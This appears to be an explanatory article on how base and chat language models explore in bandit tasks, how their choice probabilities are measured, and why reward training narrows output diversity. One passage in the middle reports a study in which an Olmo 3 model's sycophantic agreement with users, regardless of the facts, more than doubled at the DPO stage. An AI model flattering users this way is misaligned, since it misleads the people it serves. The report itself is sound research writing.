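# Base Language Models and Chat Models in Bandit and Sequential Decision Tasks

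## Base models, chat models and bandit tasks

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. A base model has been trained only to make these predictions. A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. For some open model families, researchers can download both.

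Base models and chat models may behave differently when they have to choose repeatedly and learn from the results. The simplest such task is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine (the "one-armed bandit"). A player faces several machines with unknown payout rates, plays one at a time, and tries to win as much money as possible. On each turn, the player must decide whether to play the machine that has paid best so far or try another to learn how well it pays.

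### From text prediction to a chat model

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The developer runs text through the network and adjusts its weights (its billions of internal numbers) to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. Training maximises the average of log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where π is the probability the model gives to token xₜ after everything before it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that this objective weighs every token equally, whatever its quality, and that maximising it amounts to bringing the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the training text.

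This closeness matters for choice tasks. Suppose 100 documents share an opening, and 60 continue with "F" and 40 with "J". The model scores best by giving F a probability of 0.6 and J a probability of 0.4. Giving F a probability of 0.9 would score worse because of the large penalty on the 40 documents that continue with J.

A base model is trained to continue text, so when given a question, it may answer it or write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training trains the model to answer, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT keeps the pretraining objective but uses different text. The developer collects instructions with good responses and trains the model to predict the responses.

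Preference training comes next and relies on comparisons. People, or another model standing in for them, look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these picks to train a separate reward model, which gives any response a score, and then adjusts the chat model to raise the quantity

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

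Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. The KL term measures how far the model's distribution π has moved from that of a reference model, typically the SFT version, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but no reward model. It trains the model on them directly, in a way that resembles supervised learning, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

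The last common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A checker scores the model's attempts using a test instead of opinion. For example, it checks whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known one or whether a program runs correctly. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

Pretraining and SFT train a model to match existing text, while RLHF and RLVR reward it based on evaluations of its own output. DPO doesn't fit neatly into either group because it usually trains on a fixed set of responses but also uses judgements of them.

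Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient real case because its developers released the weights after every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, maths and general knowledge, and then trained on long documents. The developers made two models from this base: a "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an "Instruct" model, which answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. A further variant, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took roughly 56 days, including about 47 for the base model.

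The training recipe varies between model families. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares base models with their own post-trained versions, lists one model, Apertus 1.5 8B, whose reinforcement learning came before its DPO. Some base models have also already seen assistant-like text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the midtraining mix. The resulting base model was trained only to predict tokens, but some of those tokens came from text that resembles an assistant's responses. Comparing such a base model with its chat version may therefore understate the effect of assistant-like text on a model's behaviour.

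A base model and a chat model made from it form a matched pair. If the developer has also released the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), researchers can identify the training stage at which a change occurred. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) does this for a habit unrelated to bandits, agreeing with the user regardless of the facts. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of such agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and remained elevated through RLVR. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, apply the same design to repeated games, with seven model families at three stages each: base, SFT, and a later checkpoint trained on preferences or rewards.

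Most bandit studies have not compared base models with chat models. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial chat models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek series. These results describe how chat models explore, but they cannot show what post-training changed because neither study tested a base model.

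### The bandit task and ways of playing it

Krishnamurthy and colleagues use the Bernoulli bandit, which has K options, or arms. Each arm a gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability μₐ and 0 otherwise. The player does not know these probabilities. In each of T rounds, it chooses one arm and sees only that arm's reward. It can learn about an arm only by choosing it, so it needs to explore.

The usual measure of performance is regret:

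R(T) = Σ (μ* − μ of the arm chosen in round t), summed over t = 1 to T,

where μ* is the payout probability of the best arm. Because the formula uses average payouts and not the rewards actually received, good or bad luck on a single pull does not enter it. In the main test of Krishnamurthy and colleagues there are five arms, one paying with probability 0.6 and the others with 0.4, so every wrong choice adds 0.2. Over 100 rounds a player who never finds the best arm has a regret of 20. One who picks at random each time has an expected regret of 16, which is not much better.

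The obvious strategy, greedy choice, is to try each arm once and then always take the one with the best average so far. But if the best arm pays 0 on its one trial and another arm pays 1, the player never tries the best arm again, because its average stays at 0 and the other arm's stays above 0. With the five arms just described, this happens in the initial trials in about 35% of games (0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴)). Trying each arm more times at the start makes this failure rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

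To avoid the trap, a player must sometimes choose an arm that looks worse. Psychologists distinguish two ways people do this, and Zhang and colleagues apply the distinction to language models. In random exploration, the player's choices vary regardless of how much it knows about each arm. In directed exploration, the player picks an arm because it knows little about it. People use a mixture of both, and experimenters can separate the two by controlling how many results a player sees from each arm before the first free choice. If the player has seen both arms equally often, picking the one with the lower average counts as random exploration. If it has seen one arm less often, picking that arm counts as directed exploration.

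A small example with two machines, F and J, shows how far the strategies differ. F has paid 1, 0 and 1 in three plays, and J has paid 0 in its only play.

A greedy player picks F. A player who is greedy 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, a simple form of random exploration, picks J in 5% of cases. Directed exploration can be written as a bonus for unfamiliar arms. One standard rule adds √(2 ln t / n) to each arm's average, where t is the number of plays so far and n is the number of plays of that arm. F then scores 1.63 and J scores 1.67, so a player following this rule always picks J.

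Another approach, Thompson sampling, chooses each arm with the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best. It keeps a distribution over each arm's possible payout rate, draws one value from each distribution, and plays the arm with the higher draw. If every payout rate was equally plausible at the start, the chance that J is the better machine after these four plays is exactly 20%, so Thompson sampling plays J one time in five. The choices look random, but how much they vary depends on the player's uncertainty, and the variation fades as evidence accumulates. The regret of such rules grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

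### One round, as the model receives it

A language model has no hands for pulling levers, so the experimenter turns the game into text. For a base model the natural form is an unfinished transcript. The four plays above might look like this:

> There are two slot machines, F and J. Each play pays 1 dollar or nothing, and the aim is to win as much as possible. Results so far: Machine F paid 1 dollar. Machine J paid 0 dollars. Machine F paid 0 dollars. Machine F paid 1 dollar. Q: Which machine comes next? A: Machine

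The text stops in mid-sentence, and whatever the model predicts next, "F" or "J", counts as its choice. An experimenter can also look at the probabilities the model gives to the two letters. A program then draws a reward, adds the choice and its result to the list, and submits the longer text for the next round. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, ran their experiments this way, updating the prompt with the model's response and the feedback. They identify their main model only as "Davinci", the most powerful of four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered at the time, so it is unclear whether it was strictly a base model. *Centaur* (2024) uses the same format for human data, presenting a slot-machine experiment with 78 people as running text, round by round, with the points after each choice.

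A chat request contains the same information in a different format. In the basic version that Krishnamurthy and colleagues use, a system message (standing instructions that precede the conversation) describes a room with five coloured buttons, states the number of rounds and the goal, and specifies how to format the answer. A user message then lists the past presses and rewards, followed by a request for the next colour. Hidden markers separate the messages, and the model writes the assistant's reply. The experimenter may replace the raw list with a summary of each button's press count and average reward, or let the model reason in writing before it answers.

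In both formats, the history is in the prompt and the model's weights don't change, which researchers call in-context learning. A model that switches from J to F after a few losses has computed a different prediction from a longer text, and if the experimenter deletes the history, the model loses what it learned. This is easy to confuse with the reinforcement learning used in post-training, where rewards permanently change the weights before the bandit game begins. In-context learning also makes the experiments expensive, because each round is a separate request. Krishnamurthy and colleagues sent about 200,000 requests to GPT-3.5 alone.

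### Entropy, temperature and calibration

At each decision the model has an action distribution, the probabilities it gives to the available arms. Entropy measures how spread out this distribution is. One multiplies each probability by the base-2 logarithm of its inverse and adds up the results, which gives a number of bits. For a 60/40 choice between two machines:

H = 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits.

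An even split between two options has 1 bit of entropy, the maximum. A 90/10 split has 0.47 bits and a 99/1 split has 0.08. High values can be a little misleading, since a 60/40 split is a real preference but has almost as much entropy as an even split.

How varied a model's choices look depends partly on temperature, a setting the experimenter applies when drawing a choice from the model's probabilities. Sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, 2 flattens a 60/40 choice to about 55/45, and 0.5 sharpens it to about 69/31. At 0 the model always takes the most likely option, so a 60/40 model and a 99/1 model make identical choices. Binz and Schulz used 0, Liu and colleagues used 0.7, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried both 0 and 1, reasoning that 0 isolates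 deliberate exploration while 1 adds external randomness.

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance. Similarly, a model's stated probabilities are calibrated if, for example, F turns out to be the better machine in 80% of the games in which the model gives it an 80% chance of being better. The probabilities behind the model's choices can also be compared with the facts, but choosing each machine with the probability that it is better is not always the right policy. With one round left, a player who thinks F is 80% likely to be better should choose F for certain, because there is no later round in which information about J could be useful. With many rounds left, Thompson sampling would choose J a fifth of the time. Entropy alone does not show whether a distribution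 is wide because the evidence is thin or because the model has ignored the evidence.

### Two open questions

Narrower output can reduce random exploration without reducing useful exploration. If post-training moves a model's choice probabilities from 60/40 to 99/1 at the same decision, the less favoured arm goes from 40 expected plays in 100 to 1, and random exploration almost disappears. But the bonus rule above explores with no entropy, while choosing uniformly at random has the most entropy possible and explores badly. A chat model could make up for lost variety with directed exploration, or the lost variety could have been only noise. Measuring how spread out the choices are can't show whether useful exploration has fallen unless we also examine which arms the model tries and when.

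The other question is which stage of training makes a model goal-directed, meaning that it chooses actions because they bring about an outcome, and changes them when the outcome or the situation changes. The reinforcement-learning stages are the obvious candidates because they reward results. Binz and Schulz lean toward this view when they argue that people learn by engaging with their surroundings, whereas a language model passively absorbs text and so should be expected to show weak directed exploration. But that text is full of people pursuing goals, and predicting the next move of a player who wants money may require something that works like wanting it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that nobody explicitly trains language models for in-context learning, which emerges from the training corpus at scale. Goal-directed choice could emerge the same way, and post-training might only make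 it easier to elicit.

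## How a model's choice is read and the comparison kept fair

A base model and its chat version may appear to choose differently because post-training changed the choice, or because of how the experimenter wrote the prompt, extracted the answer or selected the two models.

### Reading the probabilities

The most direct way to find out which machine a model would choose is to read its probabilities, without asking it to write anything. The experimenter takes four steps:

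1. Write a prompt that stops where the name of an action should come next, like the transcript above that ends in "Machine".
2. Run the model once. The output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has 151,669 entries in the Qwen3 models, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).
3. For each action, add up the probabilities of all tokens that name it. "F" after a space, "F" without one and a lower-case "f" are usually separate tokens.
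4. Divide each sum by the total for all the actions.

The model's probability of choosing action a is read as p(a) = mₐ / M, where mₐ is the probability it assigns to tokens that name action a, and M, the action-token mass, is the sum of mₐ over all actions. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses this readout to compare how well 120 pairs of base and chat models predict people's choices in games. The readout requires no sampling and works the same way for both kinds of model.

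### When little probability falls on the actions

Suppose a base model, given the slot-machine transcript, assigns probabilities of 0.20, 0.03 and 0.01 to the three F tokens and a total of 0.16 to the J tokens. The action-token mass is 0.40, so the normalised probability of F is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60. A chat model that assigns 0.594 to F and 0.396 to J has the same normalised probability of F.

The base model's figure is less reliable than the chat model's. The other 60% of the base model's probability is on tokens such as "that" or "number", which begin continuations like "Machine that has paid best so far". Many of these would name a machine a few words later. The model's real probability of choosing F would be 0.84 if they all led to F and 0.24 if they all led to J. For the chat model, with a mass of 0.99, the same reasoning leaves a range of one percentage point. The base model's entropy,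 0.97 bits after normalisation, could likewise be anywhere from 0.63 to 1 bit.

The ratio is also sensitive to small changes when the answer options hold little of the probability. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its version of the readout with a question about whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. The model gives "yes" 0.01 and "no" 0.03, which normalises to 25% for yes, though 96% of the probability is on neither answer. One more percentage point on "yes" would raise the result to 40%.

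Shapira and colleagues therefore drop a pair from a game if either model puts less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the decision tokens. Used alone, this filter removes one of the 120 pairs in their matrix games, 28 in bargaining and 68 in a persuasion game, so the results describe models that can follow the format. Chat models can fail the filter too. In the persuasion game, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model puts 92% of its probability on the decision tokens, while its chat version puts almost none there. Normalised probabilities can still be informative when a model puts little probability on the decision tokens. The original 7-billion-parameter OLMo base model puts almost none there in bargaining, yet its normalised probabilities have a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions, close to the best in the study.

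The last few characters of the prompt can determine whether a base model passes. Shapira and colleagues end their prompt with an unfinished data record whose "decision" field has no value yet. When they replaced it with a loose ending such as "Answer:", the base models' mass fell from about 90% to below 10%. In a bandit game, the mass probably also changes from round to round, because the transcript contains few examples of the pattern to continue in early rounds. Exploration is most valuable in those rounds, so a study should report the mass by round and not only as an average over the game.

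### Sampled answers and written reasoning

The alternative is to let the model write an answer and have a program search the text for an action. Researchers often have to do this with closed models, because the developers do not expose the token probabilities. Estimating probabilities this way takes many samples. Plečko and colleagues calculate that even 100 samples of one question leave an uncertainty of about 0.1, so an even split could easily show up as 40/60. Rare choices are even harder to detect. A model that gives J a probability of 1% will produce no J in 37% of batches of 100, and in those batches it will look as if it never explores.

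The mass problem also affects written answers. A base model may reply "whichever paid more", or continue the transcript with several rounds of invented payouts. Discarding such replies has the same effect as dividing by the action-token mass, and readers can't tell how much mass was missing unless the study reports how many replies were discarded.

Letting the model reason first changes what there is to measure. Probabilities read before the reasoning describe a snap answer that the model might not give after thinking. Probabilities read afterwards are usually close to 0 or 1, because the text already contains a conclusion. The quantity of interest is an average over all the reasoning texts z that the model might write:

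P(F) = Σ P(z) · P(F | z).

Suppose a model reasons in text before choosing between F and J. If 60% of its reasoning texts conclude in favour of F and 40% in favour of J, and the model then follows the conclusion with probability 0.99, the choice has an entropy of 0.08 bits after any one text but 0.97 bits across runs. Researchers can detect this variation across runs only by sampling the reasoning repeatedly. Comparing a chat model that reasons with a base model that answers at once would also be unfair, since any difference could come from the reasoning.

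An experimenter can also ask the model to state the probability. Plečko and colleagues had models pick a range, such as 0–5%, and scored the answers against US survey data from 0 (no better than a uniform guess) to 100 (indistinguishable from the data). On the simpler questions, the best score was 41 with this method and 22 with the token readout, so mixing the two methods in one comparison could distort the result. The gap is not evidence about post-training, because the main tests used chat models.

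Temperature 0 removes sampling noise, so that noise can't be measured. The model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, apart from small numerical differences between runs, so fifty repeats give about as much information as one. Fifty complete bandit games at temperature 0 will still differ, because the program draws different rewards in each. The error bars then reflect the random rewards and not variability in the model.

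### The same history and balanced labels

In free play, each model's earlier choices determine which rewards it has seen. A chat model that settled on F early might reach round 31 having played F 29 times and J once, while the base model has divided its plays evenly. If their probabilities differ at that point, the histories may be the reason. Giving both models the same fixed transcript removes this difference in histories, so the models can be compared at a single decision. Free play is still needed to measure regret, because the reward lost through poor exploration adds up over the game.

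Models can also favour a letter or a position in the list regardless of the rewards. The usual remedy is to swap the labels and average the results. Plečko and colleagues try every assignment of letters to answers, or 120 random ones if there are more than 120. For a bandit, the swap has to cover the whole history, so that every past F becomes a J and every past J becomes an F.

Averaging probabilities over the two labelings can make a model's choices look more varied than they are. If a model gives the label F a probability of 0.99 whatever the results, each machine's average probability is 0.50. This average distribution has an entropy of 1 bit, which looks like maximal exploration, but the distribution under each labeling has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Computing the entropy for each labeling first and then averaging the entropies avoids this error.

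### Separating weights from format

Researchers commonly give each model the format it was built for. The base model gets a plain transcript, and the chat model gets a chat template, which wraps the messages in special markers. The two models then differ in both weights and format, and testing both sets of weights in both formats separates the two effects. The invented figures below show the entropy of a choice, in bits, at the same decision.

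| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Chat model | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The gap between the base and chat models is 0.77 bits when each uses its usual format and 0.37 bits when both use plain text, so about half of the gap depends on the chat template. The template barely affects the base model here but greatly narrows the chat model's choices, which suggests that post-training taught the chat model to behave differently inside the template.

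Shapira and colleagues tested base and chat models with both plain text and the chat template. When both kinds of model used the same format, the base models were still better at predicting people's choices in repeated games. They won about five comparisons for every one they lost, both with plain text and with the template. The format therefore can't be the only reason for their advantage.

*Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) lacks this control. The study measured how an earlier appearance of a word changes a model's later response to it. As more items came between the two appearances, the benefit of the first held steady in base models but faded in most chat models. Only the chat models received a chat template, so the template may have contributed to this difference. Ren and Wang tried three wordings of the instructions on one pair of base and chat models, but the chat model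 received all three inside the template, so this check could not separate the effect of the weights from that of the format.

The base model's cell in the right-hand column has its own weakness. The template markers may be tokens that the model never saw in training, so a template that is familiar to one "base" model can be meaningless to another. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the Laguna models leave the markers' internal representations at their random starting values until midtraining, when they introduce the markers. Ettinger and colleagues decided against introducing them at that stage for Olmo 3. In a trial, training on text with the markers made the model emit them in its answers, and its score on a set of school maths problems fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With a template written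 in ordinary text, the score was 46.

### What a "base" checkpoint has already learned from

The term "base" is used loosely. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of evaluating base models, applies it to any model without post-training and counts midtraining as part of pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and that its data often include text formatted as instructions.

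Like Olmo 3, Qwen3 has instructions in its base training. The Qwen team used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of its pretraining text, in formats that include question-answering and instructions. Ettinger and colleagues tested the value of such data by midtraining with and without instructions and written-out reasoning, keeping the total at 100 billion tokens. The version with them did better on every group of base-model tests, scoring 48.7 in maths compared with 43.1 for the version without. Such gains give developers a reason to include assistant-like text in base training.

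A model can change more during the training that produces its "base" version than during the training that follows. *How2Everything* (2026) scores models on writing how-to procedures. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 1.59 after ordinary pretraining, 6.39 after midtraining and 5.96 after all post-training. Someone who compared only the released base and chat versions would conclude that training beyond plain text made almost no difference. Older models partly avoid this problem. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as relatively clean, but cannot rule out that Llama and Mistral base models were trained on other models' output.

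For bandit tasks, the most worrying training data is agent data, which records a program acting, receiving a result and acting again, as in a bandit transcript. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary pretraining text contains almost no agent data, but that recent coding models such as GLM-5 go through midtraining on hundreds of billions of tokens of agentic and long documents. If a checkpoint taken after midtraining responds sensibly to rewards, that is weak evidence that predicting ordinary text was enough to teach it to do so.

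Chat models are hard to match to base models. Many developers don't publish their post-training data, and some paired models are less closely related than they appear. Shapira and colleagues match models by provider, so CodeLlama and its Python variant share one chat partner, which can be a direct descendant of at most one of them. The Qwen team trained its smaller chat models largely by having them learn from larger ones, so a difference between a small Qwen3 base model and its chat version may come from the larger model and can't simply be attributed to reinforcement learning on the small one.

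### Comparing checkpoints stage by stage

With an open recipe like Olmo 3's, an experimenter can give the same bandit histories to the checkpoint from every stage and see where the entropy falls. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists usable early checkpoints, from about 8 billion training tokens up to the end of ordinary pretraining (step 656,000 for the 32-billion-parameter model). That last checkpoint comes before the developers deliberately add instruction data, so it is a better stand-in for a pure text predictor than the released base model. Tulu 3, an openly documented chat model built on Llama 3.1, allows a similar comparison even though Llama's developer keeps its own post-training data private.

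Each training stage changes both the objective and the data, so a drop at the DPO checkpoint could come from either. That checkpoint also shows only how DPO affects a model that has already been through SFT. The RL-Zero variant of Olmo 3 helps with this second limitation because it skipped SFT and DPO.

A stronger test is to rerun the training with one part changed. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) does this with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to study traces of training data. It starts from the end of ordinary pretraining and repeats midtraining on the 51 billion published tokens, with some passages replaced. It then applies SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR, with the same settings for the altered model and a control. Removing the instruction data from midtraining in the same way could show how much of a base model's behaviour in a bandit task depends on that data.

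## Why post-training narrows the choice between actions

Reward training pushes a chat model toward fewer answers than its base model gives, even when developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model. How much it narrows a particular choice depends on the rewards, the size of the penalty and the probabilities before training.

### The optimum of reward training

RLHF maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. Take a single prompt, and suppose the network can represent any probabilities over the possible answers. Training then looks for the distribution π that maximises

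Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₀ is the reference model and r(y) is the reward for answer y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the solution:

1. Add the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), which forces the probabilities to sum to 1.
2. Differentiate with respect to each π(y) and set the result to zero: r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.
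3. Rearrange to log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + c, where c is the same for every answer.
4. Exponentiate and rescale: π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

In a choice between machines F and J, Z cancels, which leaves

π(F)/π(J) = π₀(F)/π₀(J) × exp((r(F) − r(J))/β).

Suppose the base model is the reference and chooses F 60% of the time and J 40%. If F earns 0.1 more reward than J and β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of F by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, raising them from 1.5 to 11.1. The model then chooses F about 92% of the time, and the entropy of its choice falls from 0.97 to 0.41 bits.

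The table shows the same 60/40 choice for other values of β, and for a reward that favours J instead.

| β | F/J if F earns 0.1 more | Entropy (bits) | F/J if J earns 0.1 more | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62/38 | 0.96 | 58/42 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 71/29 | 0.87 | 48/52 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 92/8 | 0.41 | 17/83 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% F | 0.00 | over 99.99% J | 0.00 |

Reward training can widen a choice as well as narrow it. When the reward moderately favours the answer to which the base model gave the lower probability, the two answers' probabilities move closer together and entropy rises. If the reward difference is large compared with β, the choice narrows.

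In practice, β, the weight on the KL penalty, is often small. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) used 0.05, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) describes 0.001 as common. If two answers start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

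*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the loss of all but a few answers. Its proof shows that every action the reference model might take keeps a probability above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they ask whether all the good answers keep a high probability. Their standard is more useful for a bandit game because, in practice, a player will never choose an arm with probability 10⁻⁴³.

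### When the rewards are equal

In RLVR, a correct answer usually earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Two correct answers then have the same reward, so the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose a base model gives 30% to one correct answer, 20% to another and 50% to wrong ones. If training removes the wrong answers, the correct ones end up at 60% and 40%. Entropy falls from 1.49 to 0.97 bits, entirely because the wrong answers were removed.

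Real training runs can narrow further than this. GX-Chen and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward if they were correctly formatted. The optimal policy keeps the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, but across several values of β, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty collapsed to a single answer. That answer was usually 1, which was already more likely before training.

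Chance may explain the collapse. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyses training as a bandit problem with several equally good arms. It proves that, without a KL penalty, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithms REINFORCE and GRPO eventually put all the probability on one arm. An arm drawn more often by chance is also reinforced more often, which makes it still more likely to be drawn. A weak penalty pulls the probabilities back only slightly, which may be why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs collapsed too. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward itself, and considers insufficient exploration and weak regularisation only part of the explanation.

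A larger β should preserve more variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that it does when the base model is reasonably capable, but that it also lowers training accuracy. The loss in accuracy varies a lot between tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried six values of β, from 0.001 to 0.3, on a small Qwen2.5 model. On the PantryPlan task, the largest value gave a diversity score of 0.93 after training, compared with 0.91 before, and the model solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, the same β gave a success rate of 21%, compared with 82% for a rival method that replays earlier correct solutions.

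When Kirk and colleagues raised β, their model's summaries became less varied as well as worse, which the formula does not predict. The optimum is where training would end if it worked perfectly, and their runs may have stopped somewhere else.

### Typical text and temperature

Human raters may also break ties between equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They use the base model's log probability as a measure of how typical an answer is. Leaving out a noise term, the reward becomes

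r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y),

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Dividing by β and exponentiating turns the second term into π₀(y) to the power α/β. The optimum is then proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

When two answers are equally good, training raises the base distribution to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, and a 60/40 choice becomes 69/31, with 0.89 bits of entropy. If α is four times β, the power is 5, and the same choice becomes 88/12, with 0.52 bits.

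To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical response tended to score higher on helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

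This is good evidence that helpfulness ratings rise with typicality, but not that all of the rise is bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clearer writing may also be more predictable. The estimates also depend on HelpSteer's rating scale and use log probabilities averaged per token. Dividing 0.57 by a β of 0.05 from another study therefore would not show that post-training raises the base distribution to the 12th power.

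Lowering the temperature has the same effect as typicality bias, because it also raises every probability to a power above 1. A power of 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, so sampling the chat model at a temperature of 2 would turn the 69/31 split back into 60/40. This correction is exact when the choice is a single token, but only approximate for longer answers, because temperature acts on each token separately.

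Temperature can't undo a shift towards particular answers in the same way. In the first worked example, a temperature of 5.9 would bring 92/8 back to 60/40, but it would also flatten a 90/10 choice that training hadn't changed to 59/41. If the reward had favoured J and moved the split to 17/83, no temperature would restore the 60/40 split, because temperature never changes which answer is more likely.

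Both effects can occur together. If α and β are both 0.05 and F earns 0.1 more in true reward, the 60/40 choice becomes 94/6. A temperature of 2 removes the typicality effect but only brings the split back to 80/20.

### What supervised fine-tuning adds

SFT trains the model to match demonstrations, so it narrows a choice only if the demonstrations are less varied than the model's choices. If the demonstrations split evenly between F and J, SFT would move a model that chooses 60/40 toward 50/50. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out more varied than the target data and others less, and that fine-tuning can bring both closer to it.

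Chat demonstrations often lack variety. A developer may collect one response per prompt, in a consistent style, from a few writers or from one or two other models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

The best evidence on SFT comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which compares the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with its post-trained checkpoints. The paper measures the average difference in meaning between 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths and stories. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

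| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The effect of SFT on diversity depended heavily on the data. The Think model lost most of its diversity at SFT, where its 2.3 million demonstrations came from only two teacher models. The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, and training on data from more sources recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

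The RL-Zero result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that reward training causes the narrowing, because reinforcement learning alone left nearly all the variety in place. Reward training can still reduce the variety of answers to the kind of problem it trains on. On a set of school maths problems, the Instruct model's reinforcement-learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity. That stage had no KL penalty, so the optimum derived above does not apply to it.

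Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared Tulu 3 with its base model, Llama 3.1 70B, and found that diversity fell after both SFT and DPO. On a poem-writing task, the diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. In a study by Liu that *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites, SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Because the results for SFT differ, it would be unwise to attribute the narrowing to one stage in general.

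The Tulu result also depended on the prompt. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked the model for several poems with a probability for each, instead of one poem at a time, the score after DPO was about 30%. The model could therefore still produce much of the base model's variety, but the usual request for a single poem no longer brought it out.

### How much narrower the text becomes

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) directly measured token probabilities in Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models and their chat versions. They report the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, calculated by exponentiating the average entropy per token. A 60/40 choice between two tokens has a branching factor of 1.96, and a 92/8 choice has one of 1.32. They sampled 50 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 1, after cutting off the least likely tokens.

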